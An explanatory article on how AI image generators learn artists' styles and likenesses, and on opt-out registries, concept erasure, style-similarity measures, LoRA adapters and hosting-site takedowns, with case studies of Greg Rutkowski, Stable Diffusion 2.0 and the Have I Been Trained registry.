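# Artist opt-outs and style removal in AI image generators

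## How image generators learn a style and where it can be removed

Text-to-image generators produce pictures from a written description, called a prompt. Companies train them on very large collections of captioned images from the web, including paintings by living artists, film stills and photographs of actors and singers. Since 2022 some of these artists and performers have asked the companies to stop using their work, imitating their style or generating their faces. Melissa Heikkilä's article *This artist is dominating AI-generated art. And he's not happy about it* (2022) reports that Carolyn Henderson, who manages her husband, the painter Steve Henderson, asked Stability AI, the company behind the generator Stable Diffusion, to remove his work and got no answer. Later requests did lead to changes, but these vary a good deal, in large part because of how a generator learns a style.

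### From captions to a style

Most of the generators in these disputes are diffusion models, which start from random noise and use a neural network to remove it step by step, guided by the prompt. To train the network, software adds a known amount of noise to a captioned picture. The network then predicts that noise from the noisy picture x_t, the caption c and the step number t, which indicates how much noise was added. The error is ‖ε_θ(x_t, c, t) − ε‖², where ε_θ is the network's prediction and ε is the noise actually added. The software adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that determine what it can produce, to reduce the error slightly, then repeats the process with the next picture.

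Stable Diffusion divides this work among three parts. A text encoder turns the prompt into numbers that steer the image. The U-Net guesses the noise. An autoencoder shrinks each picture to a grid for the U-Net to work on and expands the finished grid into a full picture. Stability AI drew the model's training images from LAION-5B, a public list of about 5.85 billion image links with captions. *Opt-In Art* (Ren, Materzyńska and colleagues, 2024) puts the training of version 1.4 at 600 million images and 150,000 hours on an A100, a data-centre chip, and estimates that about a third of those images contain artwork.

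An invented painter, Jorun Aske, paints harbours at night in thick gouache, always with one orange light. If a few hundred of her pictures are in the training set with her name in the captions, the network makes smaller errors when it connects her name with thick strokes and orange light. After training, adding her name to a prompt moves any picture towards that style, even a picture of a cat or a spaceship, which she never painted. Good captions strengthen the connection. Greg Rutkowski, a Polish fantasy illustrator, had added English descriptions to his uploads for people who use screen readers, and Heikkilä gives this as one reason his name worked so well in prompts.

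In *How Many Van Goghs Does It Take to Van Gogh?*, Verma, Rassin and colleagues (2024) estimated how many training images three versions of Stable Diffusion needed to imitate an art style or a person's face. They took two sets of 400 art styles and two sets of 400 well-known people, generated 1,000 images for each, scored how closely these resembled the training images, and looked for the number of training images at which the scores jumped. The jump came at between 112 and 241 images for styles and between 234 and 527 for faces. They estimated that a direct test, training new models with more or fewer pictures by one artist, would have cost around $10 million, so they compared different artists in existing models. This method assumes that artists are comparable and that every picture has an equal effect on training, though the second assumption is probably false.

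When an artist wants to be removed, searching captions for their full name can miss most of their images. The painter Gustav Adolf Mossa had only 19 images under his full name, yet the model imitated him well because another 15,850 were captioned with just "Mossa". Similarly, a search that deleted every caption with "Jorun Aske" would miss "J. Aske, gouache". A search can also catch the wrong images, since on average only 60 per cent of those whose captions named a person or style actually showed it.

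Users can also get a style without naming the artist, by describing features such as thick gouache and orange light. In *Identifying Prompted Artist Names from Generated Images*, Su, Shechtman and colleagues (2025) found that artists' names often had little or no effect in the open models Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX, even in short prompts. They suspect that the developers had filtered the training data. They say a description might still produce the style, but they did not test this.

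Users can also supply example images. One way to use them is fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a smaller set of images. The common form of fine-tuning that needs the least computing power produces a LoRA adapter, a small file of extra weights that adds a style or subject to an existing model. Other tools, such as the IP-Adapter that *DiffSim* (2024) describes, take a style directly from a reference image.

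Ren and colleagues tested how well an image generator trained without art could learn an artist's style from a few examples. They trained the generator on 9.11 million photographs after filtering out art, and a hand check of 10,000 images from the filtered set found no paintings. They also used a text encoder trained only on text, so that it would bring in no knowledge of images. Then they trained LoRA adapters for 17 artists on 9 to 50 paintings each. When asked which output better matched an artist's style, 76.2 per cent of participants chose the adapter's images over those that Stable Diffusion 1.4 produced from the artist's name. So even if a developer removed every painting from the training set, someone with twenty scans of an artist's work could still add that artist's style to the generator.

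### Works, style and likeness

Aske might want her paintings kept out of the training data and the generated images, she might want the generator to stop imitating her style, or she might object to pictures of herself. These requests differ both legally and technically.

Her paintings have the strongest protection because copyright covers them, and a near-copy of one can infringe that copyright. But courts are still deciding whether a company may copy them for training without permission.

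Her style has very little legal protection. *Yes, But Not Always. Generative AI Needs Nuanced Opt-in* (Hutiri, Scheuerman and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Sony's AI research group, summarises the traditional position that a new work may follow the style of an older one if it does not take significant expressive parts of it. In the United States, the law firm Schwabe traces the lack of protection for personal style to section 102(b) of the Copyright Act, which keeps ideas and methods free for everyone. *Creative Ownership in the Age of AI* (2026) describes a dispute over whether this rule suits generators. Critics argue that style is often the main source of an artist's value, so a machine that supplies close substitutes can take away customers without infringing anything. Defenders answer that copyright deliberately leaves style free and that protecting it would break sharply with settled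 law. The critics' economic point seems right to the extent that buyers accept the substitutes, but it is an argument for changing the law. The US Copyright Office did not recommend that a new federal right cover artistic style, according to IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Recommends Unassignable Federal Right to Digital Replicas* (2024).

That new right was for likeness, a recognisable depiction of a particular person's face, body or voice. American protection is a patchwork that includes state rights of privacy and publicity and federal laws on trademarks and unfair trade, according to a summary on JD Supra, a legal news site. Courts also have to leave room for news, parody and art, and the U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 1* counts at least five tests they use to do so, with conflicting results in similar cases. The Office regards control over digital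 replicas of oneself as part privacy and part property. It would therefore let people license their likeness, for perhaps five or ten years at a time, but never sell it. It also favours requiring platforms to take down unauthorised replicas after notice.

On 18 June 2026 the Senate Judiciary Committee unanimously advanced the NO FAKES Act, which would create a federal right in a person's voice and likeness (McDermott, 2026, *Senate Judiciary Moves NO FAKES Act One Step Closer to Passage*). The bill would require online platforms to remove deepfakes that the person shown had not licensed (Roll Call, 2026, *AI deepfakes bill advanced by Senate Judiciary Committee*). Lawmakers were still debating it in late November (Galindo, 2026, *Bryan Lourd Urges Congress to Pass NO FAKES Act*). In the European Union, a recognisable picture of a person is normally personal data, so data-protection law also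 applies. Hutiri and colleagues report that Denmark has changed its copyright law to cover likeness in deepfakes.

A request for one of these removals does not cover the others. For example, deleting Aske's paintings from the training set does not remove the press photographs that show her face, and someone else usually owns the copyright to those photographs.

### The places where removal can act

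A developer, a platform or sometimes the artist can intervene at seven points between the original picture and the generated one. In the table, the target is Aske's style.

| Place | Who can act | Cost | What it leaves untouched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training set | Whoever compiles or filters the images | Low for one name, high for an artist who has to find every copy | Finished models; her pictures under other captions; imitations by other people |
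| Retrained model | The developer | 150,000 A100 hours for Stable Diffusion 1.4, by Ren and colleagues' count | Older versions that users have downloaded; adapters |
| Weights of a finished model | The developer, or anyone who holds the file | From a quick calculation to heavy further training | Unedited copies; her style in adapters trained afterwards |
| Text encoder and its link to the image network | The same | Low to moderate | The image network's own ability to paint that way |
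| Prompt (name refusal) | The company that runs the service | Very low | Descriptions, nicknames, uploaded examples, models that run elsewhere |
| Finished image (output filter) | The company that runs the service | A check on every image, plus the cost of its mistakes | Images the filter misses; models that run elsewhere |
| Sites that host adapters | The site's operator | Low for each file | Copies on users' own disks; new adapters from the same paintings |

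**Training set.** An artist's usual tool here is an opt-out. The oldest version is robots.txt, a file in which a website's owner lists what automatic crawlers should leave alone. Aske can use it on her own site but not on a gallery's, a fan's or a print shop's. Notices also often fail where somebody has posted them. Hutiri and colleagues cite researchers who found hundreds of millions of items with copyright or do-not-scrape notices in CommonPool, a large dataset of images and text. They also point out that if a developer trains the next generator on images from the last one, it can pick up Aske's style even if none of her pictures are in the data. An artist can act alone by treating her files before she uploads them. Glaze, for instance, adds changes too faint to notice that mislead a model about the style, but it can't protect pictures already in somebody's collection.

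Retraining an image generator can take 150,000 chip-hours, and few developers will do that to remove one painter's work. Ren and colleagues trained a model in 11,432 chip-hours, but they used a smaller dataset and produced a weaker general-purpose model. In practice, deleting work from the training set takes effect with the next version of the model, if at all.

Concept erasure means editing a trained model's weights so that it no longer produces a chosen style, person or object. *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models* (Kumar, Joly and colleagues, 2026) describes the trade-off between two ways of doing this. Further training often works but takes a lot of computation on the largest models. Calculating new weights directly takes little computation, but a weak edit leaves traces of the target and a strong one spoils other pictures. The damage builds up as a developer handles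 more requests.

Style may also be hard to target because it is spread across a model's layers. In *From Concept Erasure to Style Purification*, Zhang, Zhang and Liu (2026) took models from which they had erased a concept and moved the edited layers back into the original model one at a time to measure how much of the erasure each carried. The most important of the 16 layers carried 72.4 per cent of the effect for celebrities but 20.9 per cent for artists' styles, where the side effects also spread somewhat further into unrelated subjects. Part of this difference may come from the measures, since the experiment used a face recogniser for celebrities and a general image-text score for styles. Ordinary objects, which were scored in the same way as styles, came to 26.2 per cent, so styles are only modestly more diffuse than objects.

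**Text encoder.** If only the text encoder of an open model is edited, a user can undo the change by swapping the original encoder back in. Kumar and colleagues instead replace the narrow layer that carries the encoder's signals into the image network. Their replacement module copies the layer's behaviour but splits the signal into separate features, so they can disable those associated with the unwanted concept. Training the module doesn't require running the whole image model, which reduces the computation needed. They say the removal persists even when users have the full model file. That holds if the developer publishes only the altered version, but users can also restore the original layer in models like Stable Diffusion 3.5, where it is already public.

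**Prompt and finished image.** A rule that blocks prompts containing Aske's name takes almost no effort and can start the same day. It would also leave most prompts unaffected, since Su and colleagues found no artist's name in 74.5 per cent of a sample of 10,000 Midjourney prompts. Hutiri and colleagues would rather check at this stage whether the artist has agreed to the particular use, so that Aske could, for example, permit schoolwork and refuse advertising. A filter on finished images does not depend on what the user typed, but it needs a way to identify pictures in Aske's style.

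### Measuring whether a style is present

Anyone who wants to check that a removal worked has the same need. Researchers have four main instruments.

One is a classifier, a program that assigns each image to an artist on a fixed list. Su and colleagues assembled 1.95 million generated images for 110 artists and tried to identify the artist named in each prompt from the image alone. No method exceeded 91 per cent accuracy, and all of them did worse on long prompts. Training on images from more generators did not improve results on a generator left out of the training data, so a filter for Aske would need retraining whenever a new model appeared. Accuracy here also means recovering the name in the prompt, even though the image may show hardly any of that artist's style.

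Similarity scores avoid the fixed list. The most widely used comes from the Contrastive Style Descriptor (CSD), a model introduced in *Measuring Style Similarity in Diffusion Models* (Somepalli, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) and trained on 511,921 images with tags for artists, media and movements. CSD turns each image into a list of numbers, and training moves the lists closer together for images that share a tag and further apart for those that don't. Training also treats flipped or rotated copies of an image as the same style, but it leaves the colours unchanged because colour is part of style. The score is the cosine of the angle between two lists, with higher values for closer styles. After reviewing generated images for 96 artists, Somepalli and colleagues proposed that a score below 0.5 means the style is absent and one above 0.8 strongly suggests that it is present.

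Those two lines are not very reliable. In *When Style Similarity Scores Fail*, Frochte (2026) tested whether artists' own works are closer to each other than to anybody else's. For each of 89 artists, he took the median score among the artist's own works and subtracted the median score against the nearest rival. The result was negative for 20 artists, meaning that their works scored closer to a rival's than to each other. Isaac Levitan's landscapes, for example, score 0.289 against one another and 0.319 against those of Ivan Shishkin, another Russian painter of forests. The same problem affects generated images. The intended artist ranked first in 88 of 95 images for four artists with positive results, but in only 1 of 92 for four artists with negative results. A better calculation on the same numbers fixes some of these cases, but artists from the same tradition still overlap under every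 encoder Frochte tried. For computer game textures, *World Editing* (2026) found that CSD agreed with human judgements of style barely more often than chance (0.54 against 0.5).

CLIP, a general model that links images with text, can also score how similar two images are. Su and colleagues used it to compare images generated with and without the artist's name in the prompt. For Stable Diffusion 1.5, the similarity was 0.520 with short prompts and 0.643 with long ones, so the name changed the picture less when the prompt was longer. Verma and colleagues warn that CLIP cannot reliably separate two close styles, and Somepalli and colleagues found that it tends to match images by subject, such as two pictures of dogs, while CSD matches them by style. But the gap between the two models may be small, since CLIP did almost as well as CSD when Frochte tested whether two works came from the same artist.

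People can also judge style, but when Somepalli and colleagues asked 30 untrained volunteers to pick which of four pictures was by the same artist as a sample, most of the automatic methods did better. Expertise seems to help, since an art expert's ratings in Verma and colleagues' study closely followed the CSD scores over 20 styles. However, that was only one expert, and artists can judge imitations of their own work much more harshly. For *The Art That Poses Back*, Dinu, Mihail and colleagues (2026) used ChatGPT to make 72 imitations of works by twelve contemporary artists and asked each artist how far they recognised their own visual language. The average score was 3.58 out of 10. Five automatic measures gave conflicting results for the same images, with a near-perfect match on texture and colour but a poor one on composition. Some of this difference was expected because the prompt had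 asked for a different composition.

None of these instruments can establish for a court where Aske's style begins. Where the law does not protect style, there is no legal threshold to calibrate a score against. Copyright protects the expression in particular works, and a style score does not measure whether a picture takes that expression. A generated harbour could score very high without copying any of her paintings, while one that copied the whole layout of a painting in different colours could score low. The results also depend on which other artists are included. In one of Frochte's collections, the share of artists whom CSD failed to separate from a rival rose from 4.7 per cent among 32 artists to 14.8 per cent among 128. Somepalli and colleagues define style as whatever people identify with an artist or movement because they could build a dataset on that definition, and they say it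 is not definitive. The scores are more reliable for comparing one model before and after a change, using the same prompts and reference paintings.

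## Greg Rutkowski and Stable Diffusion 2.0

In November 2022, Stable Diffusion users compared the new version 2.0 with the previous one by eye and found that prompts naming Greg Rutkowski no longer produced pictures that looked like his. Many concluded that Stability AI had removed his work from the model. The evidence points instead to a change in the text encoder. A volunteer brought the style back the following year.

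By mid-September 2022, less than a month after Stable Diffusion's public release, Rutkowski's name had appeared in about 93,000 prompts on Lexica, a website that collects the generator's images. Picasso, Michelangelo and Leonardo da Vinci each appeared in about 2,000 or fewer, according to *This artist is dominating AI-generated art. And he's not happy about it*. Disco Diffusion, an earlier generator, had included his name as an example prompt. Many people added his name because it seemed to improve almost any picture, even if they weren't especially interested in his dragons and castles.

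Rutkowski, who has illustrated for *Dungeons & Dragons* and *Magic: The Gathering*, at first thought the attention might bring him a new audience. Then he searched for his name and found it attached to pictures he had not made. He worried that within a year he wouldn't be able to find his real work online. PetaPixel's *AI Image Generator Stable Diffusion Releases Controversial New Version* (2022) quotes him telling Forbes that the volume was "terrifying". He didn't blame people for using his name in prompts, but he saw a threat to artists' careers, and he later joined a lawsuit against Stability AI. The company's technology chief, Tom Mason, advised artists who wanted to leave the dataset to contact LAION, the separate non-profit that had compiled it.

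### Why the name stopped working

Stability AI released Stable Diffusion 2.0 on 24 November 2022. Users complained immediately, according to The Verge's *Stable Diffusion made copying artists and generating porn harder* (2022). One wrote, "They have nerfed the model," gaming slang for weakening it. Another asked, "What did you do to greg", referring to Rutkowski. The new version was also worse at generating celebrities and nudity.

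Users who missed the old prompts could go back to version 1.5, since its weights were already on people's disks, and some pointed this out on the day of the release. The Algorithmic Bridge's *Stable Diffusion 2 Is Not What Users Expected—Or Wanted* predicted that many apps would not switch to the new version. Version 1.5 was still in use in 2025, when Su and colleagues included it in their tests of artists' names.

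Users guessed that Stability AI had deleted Rutkowski's pictures or blocked his name, and later press reports also said he had been removed. Emad Mostaque, the company's founder, told The Verge that "there has been no specific filtering of artists here." The Decoder's *Stable Diffusion v2 removes NSFW images and causes protests* reports a fuller explanation he gave on Discord. Version 1 had used OpenAI's CLIP as its text encoder, while version 2 used OpenCLIP, which LAION had trained on its own public data. "OpenAI had loads of celebrities and artists, LAION does not," he wrote.

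Changing the encoder can have this effect even if every painting stays in the training set. The encoder first learns to match captions to pictures, and the developer then keeps it fixed while training the image network. If the encoder's training data included many fantasy paintings captioned with Rutkowski's name, the numbers it produces for his name already resemble those for dragons and golden light, so the image network can easily link his name to his style. If the data included few such captions, the numbers for his name carry little visual information, and the image network can learn the link only if its own training set has enough captions with his name.

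Stability AI's technical documents fit this account. *Stable Diffusion 2.0 Release* mentions a new text encoder and one filter, for adult content. The model card, the technical description that accompanies the weights, gives the filter's setting as a strict 0.1 on a detector's scale of how likely an image is to be unsafe. It lists no filter for artists. Mostaque's word alone would be weaker evidence because he had angry users to placate, though he was also conceding, to artists who might sue, that the company still trained on their pictures.

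The Algorithmic Bridge gives a third version, in which Stability AI kept the paintings but deleted famous modern artists' names from the captions. The effect on users would have been much the same. But the newsletter cites no source, and its account conflicts with Mostaque's statement that there was no filtering of artists.

Tests by outsiders also point to the encoder, though not decisively. In *Stable Diffusion 1 vs 2*, O'Connor (2022) ran the same Rutkowski prompt through versions 1.5 and 2.0, using the same settings and the same four sets of starting noise, and 1.5 came much closer to his style. Two weeks after releasing 2.0, Stability AI published version 2.1, which kept OpenCLIP but had further training with a looser adult-content filter. The original filter had removed many harmless pictures of people. In *Stable Diffusion v2.1 and DreamStudio Updates 7-Dec 22* (2022), the company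 promised better art styles and the return of many old prompts. When O'Connor repeated the comparison, 2.1 could again depict the actor Robert Downey Jr., but its Rutkowski pictures still fell short of those from 1.5.

So the filter probably explains much of the trouble with faces, but something else, most likely the encoder, made Rutkowski's style harder to reproduce. However, O'Connor judged a handful of images by eye, and Stability AI had changed the training images at the same time as the encoder. Separating their effects would require training the same network on the same images with each encoder. Mostaque's claim about OpenAI's data is also hard to check, because OpenAI never published that data. He complained that nobody knew what was in it, so he was presumably inferring its contents from the model's behavior.

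Stability AI's motive for changing encoders remains unclear. When The Verge asked whether the changes were meant to head off lawsuits, Mostaque did not answer. The Algorithmic Bridge argues that they were, because a company that wanted to protect artists would have done so from the start. Mostaque said the company switched because public training data would give it more control and might later let it offer artists an opt-out. Both motives may have played a part. Either way, the company had not granted Rutkowski a removal, and any protection he gained was a side effect that the next encoder could reverse.

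### The adapter that brought the style back

Mostaque wrote that users who wanted artists and celebrities would need to "fine-tune back in" what was missing. He compared the new model to a pizza base that anyone could add toppings to, and said that removing something from a trained model was much harder than adding it.

In 2023 a developer known as Lykon released a LoRA adapter to recreate Rutkowski's style on Civitai, a site where people share image models. Lykon explained that Rutkowski's name had been among the most popular in prompts for Stable Diffusion 1.5 and was now "mostly gone". Futurism quotes Lykon as saying of the adapter, "This isn't perfect but it's close enough." Lykon offered to take it down if Rutkowski asked.

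Adapters are small because they store only a change to the model's weights. Each layer of the image network holds a large grid of numbers, W. Training an adapter leaves W as it is and learns two thin grids, B and A, whose product has the same shape as W. When someone generates a picture, the software uses W + sBA, where s is a strength setting the user can adjust. If W is 1,024 by 1,024, it has 1,048,576 numbers, while B and A, at 16 numbers on their short side, have 32,768 between them, about 3 per cent as many. A user can load several adapters together, for example one for a painter's style and another for an actor's face.

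After a developer removes a style from a new release, people can still generate it by using the old weights, as many did with Stable Diffusion 1.5, or by training the new model on images they supply.

### How little a style needs in 2026

Hobbyists can now afford to train an adapter. *FLUX.2 Klein Training*, a guide from the German company Black Forest Labs to its small open model FLUX.2 [klein], recommends 1,500 to 2,500 training steps for a style, each a small adjustment of the weights. The smaller version of the model needs a graphics card with 12 gigabytes of memory, such as an RTX 3060, an ordinary gaming card. Training takes one to three hours and produces a file of 10 to 200 megabytes. In a worked example, Black Forest Labs suggests 15 to 20 images for graphic styles, and 7,000 steps for photorealistic styles. Batifol (2026), in *Fine-tune FLUX.2 [klein] with a LoRA under 60 minutes*,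 puts the cost at roughly $0.50 with a rented graphics card.

Krea 2, another model with downloadable weights, needs even less. Krea asks users of its training service for at least three images. fal, a company that rents out computing for such models, sets its Krea 2 trainer to 100 steps by default. At fal's price of $0.0028 a step, a default run costs $0.28.

Krea's service accepts as few as three images, but a good imitation may take more. fal's *Krea 2 Style LoRAs* is a collection of 1,503 adapters whose author used around five images for some styles and around ten for others. The author thinks earlier models rarely did so well with so few steps, but doesn't claim that so few images can produce a flawless adapter. The styles are mostly unnamed and come from the author's own archive, so the collection is poor evidence of how closely five images can capture a particular painter's style.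 Ren and colleagues' tests with named artists' paintings are better evidence.

Artists may also never learn that an adapter trained on their work exists. Krea keeps new adapters private by default, and if a user later makes one public, the training images stay hidden. An artist can complain about a file on a public page, but can't easily find one in a private account.

### What hosting sites remove

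A few large sites host most public adapters, so an artist or a depicted person has somewhere to send a request. These sites treat styles and faces very differently.

An artist who wants a model of their style removed usually has to argue copyright infringement. In *Copyright infringement*, a user called Bwant reported on Hugging Face, the largest general site for sharing AI models, that someone had trained a model on their artwork to harass them. A staff member asked the uploader to respond, then told the artist to send a DMCA takedown notice, a formal complaint of infringement under the US Digital Millennium Copyright Act, if the two could not agree. The uploader offered to remove the model if there was "a legitimate copyright infringement", which left the artist to prove it. Copyright doesn't protect a style, so the artist would have to show that the uploader had infringed by copying the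 pictures for training or that the model reproduces them, and either is hard to establish in a complaint form.

Some artists' complaints are more about mistaken identity than copying. In *Ethical issue(s)*, SorenTheTraditionalArtist asked Hugging Face to act on a model of the artist Urakata's style. According to the complaint, Urakata had not consented to the model and had asked for its removal because people were confusing the artist with an impersonator who posted generated pictures. This kind of harm has no obvious place in a copyright notice, but it is close to what Rutkowski feared when he searched for his own name.

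Civitai moved from handling complaints about faces individually to a general ban, and payment companies played a large part in the change. 404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers* reports that, under pressure from its payment processors, the site first stopped people from earning money from content that showed real people and made that content harder to find. It then lost its card processor and told users that card payments would pause from 23 May 2025 (404 Media, *Civitai, Site Used to Generate AI Porn, Cut Off*). On 22 May, Civitai banned all models and images of real people.

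Civitai's *Policy Update* (2025) calls the ban "a requirement to continue conversations with specialist payment partners". It also cites the EU's AI Act and the Take It Down Act, a new US law against publishing intimate images without consent. The ban covers private people as well as celebrities, and harmless pictures as well as sexual ones, including a fan's drawing of Indiana Jones if the face is Harrison Ford's. Civitai said it was working on ways to verify consent, which might let some of these models return. The announcement does not extend the ban to artists' styles.

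Under the ban, Civitai deleted at least 50,000 models of real people, according to Laura Wagner and Eva Cetinic of the University of Zurich. Card payments later returned through the processor Stripe on a separate service, Civitai Green, and Civitai credited its moderation for this. The payment companies got the models removed within weeks, which the people depicted could hardly have done by reporting files one at a time. But the companies' power depends on what they are willing to be associated with, and nothing in this episode suggests that they would cut off a site for hosting models that imitate a painter's style.

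Many of the deleted models survived elsewhere because users had begun archiving them before the ban took effect. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* found more than 5,000 of them on Hugging Face under names such as "LORA" or "Test model". The archivists ran a separate website where people could look up a deleted model by its old name or its hash, a code calculated from the file's contents. Hugging Face bans sexual content made without explicit consent, but its content policy at that time did not expressly forbid models of real people. Some models of real people have a defensible use, such as satire of Vladimir Putin, but most in the archive depicted female celebrities.

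Hugging Face could have used the same hashes to find exact copies, but that method fails if the file is altered even slightly. A moderator then has to work out what the adapter does. *Discovering Undisclosed Concepts in LoRA Adapters for Diffusion-Based AIGC Models* (2026) explains why this is hard. Sites still rely heavily on the descriptions, tags and sample images that uploaders provide. Software can compare a model's output with and without the adapter, but an adapter often changes related content too, so the comparison may not isolate what the uploader trained it on. Other software can test for a particular person or style, but a moderator first has to guess which one to test for.

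More than a year after Civitai's ban, the European watchdog AI Forensics found that seven of the nine top image tools on Hugging Face would undress a woman in response to a plain prompt, according to Stan (2026) in *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds*.

### The case for style adapters

People who defend unrestricted models often compare them to ordinary tools. A moderator of Unstable Diffusion, a group that set out to build image models without content limits, argued that nobody restricts what an artist can draw with a brush. Some users of version 2.0 wanted a compromise. One reader of The Algorithmic Bridge welcomed the loss of famous names from the base model because people could still train a style themselves, ideally on images they had permission to use. Artists might also sell cheap pictures made with an adapter trained on their own work.

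The brush comparison works well for gouache or for fantasy painting in general, which no one person owns. It works less well for Lykon's adapter, which encodes one living painter's decisions about light and composition. But human illustrators also learn from Rutkowski and sell what they paint. The stronger objection is that the adapter supplies cheap substitutes under Rutkowski's name, although he opposed it.

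Lykon could have met part of that objection by publishing the adapter without Rutkowski's name. That would have eased his first complaint, because fewer imitations would have appeared in searches for his name. But the adapter would still have competed for the same commissions, and it would have been much harder for Rutkowski to find it and ask for its removal.

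## The Have I Been Trained registry and Stable Diffusion 3

Within weeks of releasing Stable Diffusion 2.0, Stability AI promised that artists could opt their pictures out of the training data for the next major version, Stable Diffusion 3. By the deadline in March 2023, the opt-out list had about 80 million entries. Stability AI repeated the promise to the US Senate that summer, but artists still cannot confirm that the company kept it.

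### How the registry worked

The list belonged to Spawning, an organisation that Mat Dryhurst and his wife, the musician Holly Herndon, founded in September 2022 to give artists more control over training data. Its website, Have I Been Trained, is a search engine for LAION-5B. Artists need one because LAION-5B lists links to pictures rather than the pictures, so the site follows the links and displays what it finds. Xataka On's *‘Have I Been Trained?’ Is a Site That Helps You Find Out* describes three ways to search: uploading an image to find similar ones, entering a website's domain, or typing words related to the picture.

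Artists who found their own work could mark it for exclusion. Spawning reviewed each claim by hand and added the image's address to its Do Not Train Registry, according to The Decoder's *Artists remove 80 million images from Stable Diffusion 3 training data*.

Developers consult the registry through an API, which lets one program query another. Spawning's *Opt-outs that Work in the World of AI Data Scraping* explains that to train a model on LAION-5B, a developer runs a program that follows each link and downloads the image. Spawning's Data Diligence software checks the addresses against the registry at that point, so the developer can skip the listed ones. A robots.txt file works less well here because crawlers read it when they first collect links from web pages. The program that later downloads the images goes straight to the files and usually doesn't read it. Training may also begin months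 or years after the links were collected. Spawning argues in *Reflections on the Hamburg Court’s Ruling on LAION* that checking at training time therefore respects artists who have changed their minds in between.

In December 2022 Spawning announced that Stability AI would honour the list for Stable Diffusion 3. VentureBeat quotes Emad Mostaque as saying, "There is no legal reason for this we believe." He wanted to see how models trained on different datasets would compare, and he expected most people to opt in eventually. He also called the scheme "quite difficult due to size" and asked what should happen when an artist's image is on a news site. Artists had until 3 March 2023 to add their pictures to the list.

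### What the 80 million counted

Artists used the website to mark just over 40,000 of the 80 million images individually, or about one in 2,000, according to Open Future's *Spawning.ai announces to have collected opt-out requests for 80 million artworks* (2023). The rest came through platforms such as ArtStation, a portfolio site popular with game artists, and large rightholders such as Shutterstock, which licenses stock photographs. Some were listed because an artist had changed a setting on a platform, and others because the platform opted them out by default. The total is therefore a poor measure of how many artists objected or had even heard of the scheme.

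The 80 million opted-out images are about 1.4 per cent of LAION-5B, which has about 5.85 billion entries. The Decoder gives about 3 per cent because it compares them with the roughly two billion images that Stability AI had used for training. That figure is right only if all the opted-out images were among those two billion.

Neither percentage is the share of art that artists withdrew. Most images in LAION-5B are probably not art. Ren and colleagues estimated that a third of Stable Diffusion's training images contain artwork. If that holds for all of LAION-5B, the dataset has nearly two billion such images, and 80 million would be about 4 per cent of them. But that assumes every opted-out image was art, which is unlikely given Shutterstock's contribution. The registry also counts web addresses, so one painting on five websites can appear five times.

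The overall share matters little to an individual artist, who needs to know how many of their own pictures remain in the training set. A few hundred can be enough for a model to learn a style.

The list kept growing after the deadline. In July 2023 Ben Brooks, Stability AI's head of public policy, told a Senate subcommittee that the company had received over 160 million opt-out requests, which would be about 2.7 per cent of LAION-5B.

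### One painter's request

Suppose Jorun Aske, the invented painter of night harbours, wants to keep a painting of a ferry out of future models, and there are copies of it on four websites. Spawning's *One Size Does Not Fit All* recommends a different method for each situation and compares the methods to slices of Swiss cheese that cover one another's holes.

| Copy of the painting | How she can register it | What can go wrong |
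|---|---|---|
| Her own website | She registers the whole domain once, using an official email address | Pictures she embeds from another host are not covered |
| A gallery's page, listed in LAION-5B | She finds the picture on Have I Been Trained and marks it | The gallery moves the file to a new address |
| A print shop's page, not in LAION-5B | She uses Spawning's browser extension on the page | She has to know that the page exists |
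| A fan's social media post | The same | Somebody shares the picture again at another address |

If Aske registers the first three copies but never finds the fan's post, a developer can follow the registry exactly and still train on her painting. Spawning acknowledges that there is no effective way to tell developers "never use any image that looks exactly like this one". The image at a registered address can also change, and her opt-out would then protect an unrelated image.

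Developers could close part of this gap. *Scaling Rectified Flow Transformers for High-Resolution Image Synthesis* (2024), Stability AI's technical paper on Stable Diffusion 3, describes software that groups training images by appearance and meaning to remove duplicates. A developer could use similar groups to drop every copy of a painting when one copy is on the registry. This would remove some images by mistake, since two photographs of the same lighthouse can look alike, and it might also remove a copy the artist had licensed. But Aske would no longer have to search the web for every copy of the ferry.

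She also can't withdraw pictures that developers downloaded before she registered them. If a company reuses training images it saved in 2022, it downloads nothing new, so a check at the download stage never runs. The company would have to compare its saved addresses with the current registry. The registry also doesn't change finished models. The Copyright Alliance's *Separating Fact from Fiction in the Senate IP Subcommittee’s AI Hearing* objects on behalf of copyright owners that Stability AI had already trained models on creators' works, so it was too late to opt out of those models.

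She also can't control other people's imitations of her harbours, and a future model can learn her style from them. In 2024, Matty Burnham, a British watercolour artist, found a Pinterest account that made AI versions of his paintings and sold them through fake profiles on Shopify, Facebook and Instagram, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Artists are quitting Instagram and Facebook* (2026). He traced the account to Ho Chi Minh City but never learned who ran it. Registering his watercolours would not have covered the imitations.

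### Whether Stable Diffusion 3 left the images out

Stability AI made its clearest commitment in *Artificial Intelligence and Intellectual Property*, where Brooks (2023) promised in written testimony to honour the 160 million requests "in upcoming training for new Stable Diffusion models". PetaPixel's *Stability AI Boss Admits to Using ‘Billions’ of Images Without Consent* (2023) reports that when Senator Mazie Hirono asked him about payment at the hearing, Brooks said the company would certainly use images if robots.txt allowed it and nobody had opted them out. He added that it had "no arrangement in place" to pay for the billions of images in its initial training.

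A month later, Brooks (2023) repeated the promise in *Response to questions from Senator Tillis*. He also wrote that developers should screen their datasets for opt-outs, but might choose to keep those datasets closed. If they do, the public has to trust that they have done the screening.

The Stable Diffusion 3 paper, published in March 2024, lists three filters for the training data, which removed sexual content, images with low aesthetic scores, and duplicates. It does not mention a filter for opt-outs. This is weak evidence that Stability AI did not keep its promise to remove opted-out images. The paper presents the filters as ways to limit what the model can do wrong, and a company might well remove opted-out images at an earlier stage and see no reason to mention it in a technical paper. Still, Stability AI had made the promise in public and to the Senate, and it could have confirmed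 in one sentence of the paper that it had kept it.

Outsiders could check earlier versions more easily. Stability AI had trained them on a public list of images, so artists could look up their own pictures, as Brooks pointed out in his testimony. The company has not released a comparable list for Stable Diffusion 3. Anyone who had the list of Stable Diffusion 3's training images and a copy of the registry from March 2023 could count the addresses that appear in both.

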